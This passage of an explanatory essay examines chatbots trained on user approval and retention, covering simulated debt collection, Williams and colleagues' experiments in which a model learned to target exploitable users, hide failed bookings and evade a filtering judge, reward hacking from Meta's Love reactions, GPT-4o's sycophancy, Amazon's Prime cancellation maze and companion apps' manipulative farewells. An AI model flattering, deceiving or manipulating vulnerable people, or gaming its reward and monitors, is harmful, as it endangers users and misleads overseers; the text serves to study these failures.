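In DebtBench, a language model produces the debtor's agreement. One of the simulated debtor's eight strategies is "false compliance", which means agreeing with no plan to pay, and such an agreement still counts as a success. Real borrowers in China often broke their promises to an AI caller. Choi and colleagues also found that an early AI call made people more likely to miss payments many months later, which can't be measured in a simulation that ends with the chat.

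Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they also hold the debtors' income and assets fixed, although a lost shift or a sick child often breaks a repayment plan. Twenty annotators with experience in finance rated the realism of the conversations at about 4 out of 5. This realism makes the simulation useful for catching rude or confusing replies before a customer sees them, but the ratings don't establish that a simulated debtor gives in to pressure at the same point as a frightened person.

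A collector model may also adapt to the particular model it practices against. In the EQ-Negotiator experiments, GPT-4o-mini played every debtor. When the debtor had no assigned emotion or tactic, a GPT-4o-mini collector using the method reached agreement every time, compared with 70 to 90% for the other three models. Long and colleagues suspect that identical models reach agreement more easily. DebtGPT and its test debtor both come from the Qwen family, and Yang and colleagues could check for this effect by having a different company's model play the debtors. To learn whether the repayment plans help or hurt people, a lender would have to follow real borrowers for the length of the plan and record missed installments, new loans and rent arrears.

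## Chatbots trained on user approval and retention

The debtor's satisfaction was one part of DebtGPT's training reward. Some companies train consumer chatbots on satisfaction more directly, using thumbs-up buttons or data on which users return. This feedback is free, and it often reflects real quality, because people dislike wrong and useless answers. But people sometimes approve of replies that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested in simulation what a chatbot learns from such approval.

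### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They placed it in four settings where a harmful reply could get more approval than a good one.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels drawn to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
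| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Advice that leads the user to try it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks about a political issue | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy setting covers twelve problems, including gambling, overspending and drinking. Language models simulated all the users. One model generated about 128,000 opening situations, and others rated the replies.

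The assumptions about approval are more believable in some settings than others. Any customer might thank a chatbot for a booking that never happened, because the customer can't see that the attempt failed. In the advice setting, simulated users who take the risk have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

### How the model learned from thumbs-up ratings

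Real users usually rate one reply at a time, with no second reply to compare it with. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only separate examples of good and bad replies. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talked with simulated users, in 160 conversations per environment.
2. The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The score was the average rating, $\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the probability that the model gave to rating $k$.
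3. The software labeled the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", which is ten of each out of 160.
4. KTO made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. The updated model then began the next round.

Some replies were, by chance, slightly more indulgent than others. When those got higher ratings, the next round of training started from a more indulgent model, so harmful behavior developed without anyone telling the model to flatter or lie. It appeared within a few rounds and kept getting worse. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wrote that she was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The trained model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

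### The 2% result

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic in the therapy setting, so they changed most of the users there to approve of honest help instead. The remaining, exploitable users still approved of harmful encouragement. The model could also read a short profile of each user, similar to the memory some chatbots keep. Exploitable users' profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence.

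Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits. It behaved appropriately with the vast majority of the others. Some invented ratings show why training leads there:

| Policy | Rating from 980 ordinary users | Rating from 20 exploitable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
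| Encouraging only with exploitable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Targeting adds only 0.12 points to the average, but it gives the highest average of the three. For the same reason, the lender in the earlier example sent its warnings only to the 20 people in hardship.

Williams and colleagues also took a model trained with 10% exploitable users and gave it the same message with different user profiles. In the message, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small amount would help him get through the week. When the profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take it. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model urged him not to and offered to help him find alternatives.

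A model can learn to target exploitable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In a follow-up test, the two groups' profiles differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. Similarly, the system in the earlier lending example could identify people in hardship from their missed payments.

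In another test, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could identify exploitable users only from the rest of the conversation. It made many mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. With the invented ratings above, encouragement gets a higher average rating once the chance that a user is exploitable exceeds 50%. Half the users in this test were exploitable, so weak signs were enough. If exploitable users were rarer, the model would need stronger signs, and fewer ordinary users would get harmful replies by mistake.

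### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples, which favor harmless replies, into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but none of the versions was clearly best.

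Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge missed much of this, even though it could see the failed attempts and had been instructed that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. Customers would probably find the new behavior harder to detect too, since they would discover a false confirmation at the airport but might never learn of a failed booking if they had decided against the trip.

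The judge did better in the therapy and politics settings, where most of the conversations it let through looked harmless, but the model still learned harmful behavior from them. After the judge removed the worst replies, the best-rated ones left were often borderline, and training on those was enough to move the model toward replies the judge would have rejected. A filter on training data removes examples of a harmful reply, but the model can still produce that reply, whereas an action mask would block it.

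### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. One test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether a model praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. They also ran a third test, which measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic language.

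Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same on the tests as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original. The test questions contain no profile of a dependent user, so they don't trigger the harmful behavior. Adding safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them while leaving most of the harmful behavior in place.

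A language model judge could detect the harmful therapy replies when given conversations like those used in training. But usually only the developer has such conversations, so an outside tester who doesn't know which kind of user to imitate could easily miss the problem.

### Reasoning that justified the reward

In some tests, the therapy model wrote out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Training had not involved a scratchpad, yet the reasoning nearly always supported whatever reply training had rewarded, usually by claiming that the reply was good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, the model wrote that the drug was the only way for him to keep his job. It also gave retention as a reason, writing that agreeing with him would "keep him coming back to therapy". With the other profile, the model wrote about the dangers of a relapse.

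Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They interpret it cautiously, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its reply. They also pressed the model in their instructions to keep explaining its motives, since its first explanations had been vague. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that such reasoning increased during training in all five settings they studied, and that it sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged.

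### Limits of the simulation and newer evidence

The simulation shows that training on approval can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in real products. Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, and the Gemma-2 models that also became more harmful, with up to 27 billion parameters, are small by current standards. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training became unstable when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten. They also decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, and nobody knows how many real people do so. No published study seems to have repeated the 2% test with real users, which would raise ethical problems.

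More recent models can target vulnerable people without being trained on user approval. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer service assistants for invented companies. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other without the customer's knowledge. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

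Each message from a vulnerable customer had a matched version with the opposite statement, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Jiang and colleagues measured targeting as

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}}),$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the promoted option. A positive $\tau$ means that the sales goal increases such replies more for vulnerable customers than for others.

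Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the promoted option, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money trouble. Across the nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. These figures rose to 15.8 and 11.6 when the models were promised points for success and told to consider what the customer feared. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know more.

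Two models from OpenAI showed no significant targeting. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the promoted option. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but it was less likely to exploit the situation of customers who were short of money. A company can therefore sell products that don't target customers in this way.

These customers were synthetic too, and the behavior came from an instruction rather than training. The experiment also covered only single replies and didn't test whether real customers would follow the advice. But it shows that current models can readily exploit a weakness that a customer discloses, so training on approval would not have to teach this from scratch.

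Jiang and colleagues' results also help explain why filtering worked poorly in the simulation. Language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time on average when judging whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained for the task reached 83% when it could read both the customer's message and the reply. It missed more cases among vulnerable customers than among the matched controls, perhaps because comforting and exploitative replies use many of the same words.

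### Chai's retention trials

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its customers' behavior to choose replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had adapted using novels and other literature. For each message, it wrote four possible replies, and a smaller model selected the one with the highest predicted reward:

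$$r = \arg\max_{r' \in S} R(r'),$$

where $S$ is the set of four replies and $R$ is the predicted probability that the user will respond as the company wants. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot itself. It tried three versions of $R$, which predicted that the user would continue the conversation, that the user wouldn't ask for a different reply, or both.

Chai assigned new users to one of the three versions or to a chatbot without selection, and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without selection.

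| What the selected reply was likely to achieve | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error for retention is about 4.5 points in each case. The paper doesn't give the underlying retention rates. If 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

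The version that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected increased retention twice as much, so part of the gain probably came from better replies. But users may accept a reply that encourages a harmful habit. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for another reply, ratings and retention, none of which shows whether people were better off. They also didn't compare lonely or distressed users with others, though the selection model used the recent conversation and could have favored different replies for them.

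In 2023, a widow blamed her husband's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot on Chai's platform. Williams and colleagues say that the published messages resemble those in their simulations and could have resulted from the company's pursuit of engagement. That explanation is conjecture, and the retention trials can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Meta has published a more informative test with real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these reactions and added its prediction to a reward that already covered helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to chatbots trained with different weights on this prediction. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

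| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, but scores for both fell as the chatbots trained on Love became more cheerful. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so these chatbots also learned to end conversations, in some cases by saying goodbye in every reply. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, which a user in distress may need. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Some companion apps do the opposite of ending conversations and try to keep people from leaving.

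Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. These uses may attract many lonely people, but Han and colleagues didn't examine whether the chatbots treated lonely users differently or harmed them.

Real feedback is also much sparser than simulated feedback. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, while Williams and colleagues had a rating for every conversation. This makes targeting harder to learn, but not impossible. Meta's training data contained 100,000 hearts, so if 2% had come from exploitable users, the model would have had 2,000 examples to learn from.

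Engagement is still a goal for such chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot optimized for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 rounds of improvement. The paper lists detecting reward hacking reliably as one of the remaining problems.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI normally combines several rewards in training, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control.

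An invented example shows how a second reward can have that effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, training favors flattery once

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The main reward still favors honesty, but it no longer decides the outcome.

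OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. The company has since said this was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o were also more likely to come back every day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if it means asking people weeks later whether the advice was good. But if it means counting how many users return,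 OpenAI would be relying on a measure that had favored the sycophantic version.

OpenAI's account is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the company admits that a real product became sycophantic and that user feedback probably contributed. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and, unlike Meta, hasn't published a test that separates their effects. It also hasn't reported whether the update flattered vulnerable people more than others. Unlike the model in the 2% experiment, the updated model was so sycophantic with ordinary users that they complained within days. A model that flattered only a small minority might have stayed in use much longer.

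### What changed after the rollback

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when users' ratings are good. But the restored version was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside researchers found it better at recognizing mental health problems.

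Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. More plaintiffs have since sued, alleging that ChatGPT harmed vulnerable users. The cases alone can't show how much the chatbot contributed, because some of these people might have had a crisis anyway.

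An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, which could explain this, but the result is still a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that people are doing well.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored the older model after paying customers asked for its warmth and conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). The company removed it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, according to The Decoder. Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. It may also have harmed some of the users who loved it, so a user's wish to keep a chatbot isn't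 enough to show that it is good for them.

OpenAI also remained under pressure to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Slingshot AI also uses retention as a target for Ash, its mental health support chatbot, but limits how the chatbot can pursue it. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the company tests new instructions for Ash on real users. The company first rules out any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then compares the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. The paper argues that people have to keep using Ash before anybody can measure its clinical benefits. That argument is reasonable for a new service, but the safeguard depends on the kind of tests that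 missed the change in Williams and colleagues' models.

### Testing for harm to a small group

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. A new version that harmed all of these people could still get a higher average rating if it pleased everyone else slightly more.

A company could look for such harm by giving the old and new versions of its chatbot the same message with different user profiles, as Williams and colleagues did. It could then use Jiang and colleagues' formula to check whether the update had increased harmful replies more for vulnerable users than for others. The test doesn't expose any real person to the new version, and it would probably have caught the therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users. But it covers only the differences that testers think to include, and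 few would have thought to vary a user's favorite color. This is one reason researchers also try to detect manipulation from a model's internal activity.

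## Subscription cancellation and goodbyes to companion apps

A company that measures retention has the most to gain from keeping customers who have already decided to leave, such as those who click "cancel" or type "goodbye" to a chatbot. Amazon's Prime membership and a group of companion apps offer detailed evidence of the tactics used at that point. Neither case is known to involve a learning system that found the tactics by itself, but the tactics improved the kind of numbers that companies use as rewards for such systems.

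### How a customer cancelled Prime

In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the cancellation process, known inside Amazon as Iliad. Amazon launched it in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023. Joining took one or two clicks, while leaving from a computer took at least six.

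| Page | What the customer saw | Clicks that led toward cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's website | A menu with "Prime Membership" as the eleventh item in its third column | "Prime Membership" |
| Prime Central | A button that opened three options: share benefits, get a reminder before renewal, or end membership | "Manage Membership", then "End Membership" |
| First Iliad page | A summary of the services the customer had used, with links to deals, videos and music | "Continue to Cancel" |
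| Second Iliad page | Annual billing, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about lost offers | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Third Iliad page | Five options: a reminder, keeping the membership, pausing it, ending it on a later date, or ending it now | "End Now" |

The button marked "End Membership" only opened the first Iliad page. From there, clicking on a video, a discount or a reminder took the customer out of the cancellation process without ending the membership. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks on eight pages. People who had joined through a Fire TV couldn't cancel on it.

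Some of these pages could help a customer. A member on food benefits may not have known about the lower price, and pausing the membership stopped the charges. The FTC also stresses that only one of the last five options ended the membership immediately. But another, "End on [date]", stopped it from renewing, though without a refund. Showing "Remind Me Later" four times to someone who had asked to leave is harder to defend.

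### What Amazon knew

According to the FTC, Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad was introduced, according to internal documents obtained by the news site Insider. That figure includes both people who changed their minds and people who gave up trying to cancel.

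The public version of the complaint blacks out a more useful number, the share of people who entered Iliad, didn't cancel, and then used no Prime service for 30 days. Someone who pays for a month without using Prime probably wasn't persuaded to stay by a reminder of its benefits. The share who entered and didn't cancel is also blacked out. In December 2020, an employee group told executives that some customers left the process partway through because they thought they had already cancelled.

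A 2021 memo then listed options for how easy cancelling should be. One was to simplify the process for some customers "while taking others through a longer path", and another was to let everyone cancel with one click. The executives made no changes at that point. The first option would have been a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, because the amount of obstruction would have depended on the customer.

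The FTC's evidence about tests covers sign-up more fully than cancellation. In 2018, Amazon tried a clearer sign-up page on a small group of customers, changing a button that enrolled people in Prime from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial". Subscriptions fell, and Amazon dropped the change. It made similar changes across the United States in September 2020, then reversed them when they threatened Prime's financial targets.

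If some people had been joining by accident, a successful fix should reduce subscriptions. According to an internal memo from 2020, clearer designs were a way to "right size" membership to people who had meant to join, but such projects kept losing out to ones that increased membership.

Each department's position in the disagreement largely matched how Amazon judged its performance. The Prime department was judged mainly on subscriptions and opposed changes that would reduce them. The design department, judged partly on how many customer frustrations it removed, wanted the changes. One employee pointed out that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be "just the last bit of money to make rent."

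### The settlement and Amazon's position

On September 17, 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing all of Prime's terms. A jury trial on the remaining claims was expected to last 30 days, but Amazon settled on the second day for $2.5 billion, according to Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion to customers.

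Amazon must let people cancel Prime easily and without charge by the same method they used to join, and an outside monitor will check compliance, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. Amazon told reporters that these terms largely matched the process it had used for several years. The FTC said Amazon had changed Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, in the United States only about two and a half years earlier, under pressure from the agency.

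Neither Amazon nor the two executives included in the settlement admitted guilt (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025). The judge's ruling concerned sign-ups, so no court decided whether Iliad was illegal. The FTC also chose which internal emails to quote, and a trial would have let Amazon put them in context.

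The $2.5 billion settlement is one of the largest the FTC has ever reached, but it equals less than three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which was more than $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

### How testing can lead to obstruction

A company can end up with a process like Iliad even if nobody sets out to trap customers. In an A/B test, the company shows each customer one of two versions of a page at random, then keeps the version that scores better. Suppose a version scores better when fewer people complete their cancellations. The invented figures below show results for four versions, each with 1,000 people who click "cancel", and each version adds one change to the previous one.

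| Version | Finish cancelling | Decide to stay | Give up, or wrongly think they have cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmation page | 950 | 40 | 10 |
| Add a discount offer | 880 | 100 | 20 |
| Add a page listing the benefits | 830 | 105 | 65 |
| Make "Keep my benefits" the brightest button | 770 | 105 | 125 |

The discount persuades 60 more people to stay and traps ten. The next two changes persuade only five more and trap 105. All three win their tests because the company sees only the first column, where each looks like progress. Each designer may have proposed something reasonable, such as reminding customers what they are about to lose.

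Small losses also multiply. If 5% of people drop out at each of six clicks, the share who finish is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74,$$

so about a quarter fail to cancel, though no single click looks like much of a barrier. A test that removed one click would show a modest rise in cancellations and count as a failure.

A bandit algorithm could also choose a different version of the cancellation process for each type of customer. People who are tired, ill or unused to websites are more likely to get stuck, so the longest process would retain the most of them. To detect whether customers stayed because they got stuck, the company could check how many of them used the service afterward.

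If the FTC's account is right, Amazon's obstruction was at least partly deliberate. According to the FTC, employees repeatedly warned executives about the confusing designs, but the executives kept them because clear designs reduced subscriptions. The tests explain why the confusing designs kept scoring higher, but people chose what the tests measured and saw the warnings.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

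The best-known experiments on how well dark patterns work also concern signing up. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. With simple buttons to accept or decline, 11.3% signed up. A mild dark pattern, which labeled acceptance as the recommended choice and asked people why they were declining, raised the rate to 25.8%. An aggressive version added several screens of information and a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% signed up.

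The aggressive version made participants angry, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash. A company that optimized for sign-ups and used complaints as its only warning would therefore tend to settle on mild tricks, and in this experiment people with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, obstruction, hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective tactics.

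*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on the difference by education. It again found that dark patterns worked, but found only weak evidence that income, education or age made people more susceptible. Requiring people to enter payment details afterwards made the tricks much less effective. If susceptibility does not depend much on income, education or age, protecting only groups defined by those traits would miss many of the people affected. Even if a trick works equally well on everyone, it can do more damage to someone with no savings.

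### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Users of companion apps sometimes say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched existing conversations for 60 farewell phrases such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those on Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells appeared in more than half of the longest conversations, partly because a longer conversation has more chances to include one of the phrases. A goodbye is a clear signal that the user is about to leave, and it gives the software a chance to reply.

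De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot, then the researchers sent a prepared goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The abstract calls these "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers checked each reply for manipulation.

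| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper gives the overall share as 43% in the abstract but 37.4% in the results section. The second figure is the better one to use because it matches the counts for the five apps other than Flourish, which add up to 374 of 1,000 replies. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

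De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether such replies keep people talking. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know about it in advance.

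| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at something left to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
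| Begs the user not to leave | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

(A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit. The experiment didn't test it.)

All five replies significantly increased messages, words and time. The paper's headline result is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", which appears to refer to the increase in messages, from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds to a 15-minute chat. That is a small burden on one evening, but it could add up for someone who uses the app every day.

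### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of the extra engagement each feeling could explain. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it.

Curiosity helped explain the effect of "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The reply leaves out what that thing is, and the easiest way to find out is to write back. In a sample of people who wrote back, all showed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say.

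Anger was associated with more messages and words after all five replies, but not with more time. People who feel that someone is trying to control them often want to reassert themselves, and here they did so with short, sharp answers. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" A reward based on the number of messages would score that question the same as a friendly one.

Many people also stayed to be polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative reply. About 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening when Jessie's reply described grabbing their arm.

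The evidence on feelings is weaker than the evidence on behavior. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation had ended, so the extra minutes may have affected how they remembered the goodbye. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt may matter more to a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### The cost to the company

These tactics can hurt the company too. In their final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and more likely to think the company could be legally liable. Coercive or needy wording had the strongest effects. People only said they intended to quit or criticize the app, and people don't always follow through on such intentions.

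A company that tracked only messages per session would miss this effect, while one that tracked subscriptions for several months might notice it. But tracking either one would not necessarily lead the company to drop the hint. Among the people who wrote back, only 4% reacted negatively to the hint, compared with 33% for the grabbed arm, and the hint kept people talking the longest. Complaints would be a poor way to find the manipulation, as with Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark pattern.

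### Did the apps learn these replies?

The audit doesn't show that any app learned these replies from a reward for retention, because De Freitas and colleagues saw only what the chatbots wrote, not how the companies had trained them. They point out that the companies earn more when people stay longer, so the companies have an incentive to keep them. But a language model could also produce a clingy farewell because it was trained on a lot of romantic fiction, because the company's instructions describe a devoted partner, or because a user wrote the character that way, as can happen on Character.ai, where users create the characters.

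Two results fit poorly with the simple explanation that the apps learned manipulative farewells through training for retention. Chai, which has published its method of selecting replies for retention, had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. Also, the two tactics the apps used most were the two that worked least well in the experiment, whereas a system trained to prolong conversations should favor the hint. Neither result is conclusive, since Chai may have changed its methods and the participants weren't the apps' usual customers.

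Flourish did not respond manipulatively when users said goodbye, which shows that a companion app can avoid doing so. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to the app's focus on wellness, but unlike the other apps, Flourish was also run by a public benefit corporation and had no paid extras at the time. A company could find out whether retention training makes its own chatbot manipulative by comparing the chatbot's replies to the same goodbyes before and after that training.

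### Cancellation rules in the United States

The FTC adopted a national "click to cancel" rule in late 2024 that would have required companies to make canceling as easy as signing up. According to Bode's *click to cancel*, gym companies, marketing firms and insurers sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, before it took effect. The court ruled on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC can still bring individual cases under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the law it used against Amazon.

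States and cities have filled part of the gap. California and Colorado have similar laws, and New York City's rule took effect on October 1, 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*). The city requires a simple cancellation process that mirrors how the customer signed up. Officials estimate that this could save residents up to $162.5 million a year.

A rule of this kind works like an action mask, because it stops the company from using a longer cancellation process, whatever its tests show. An inspector can check compliance by counting clicks, without establishing anyone's intent or whether a particular customer is vulnerable. But the rule covers only cancellation. A person who says goodbye to a companion app usually plans to return the next day, so the rule doesn't limit how the chatbot can reply.

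### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, could cover both situations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the act entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

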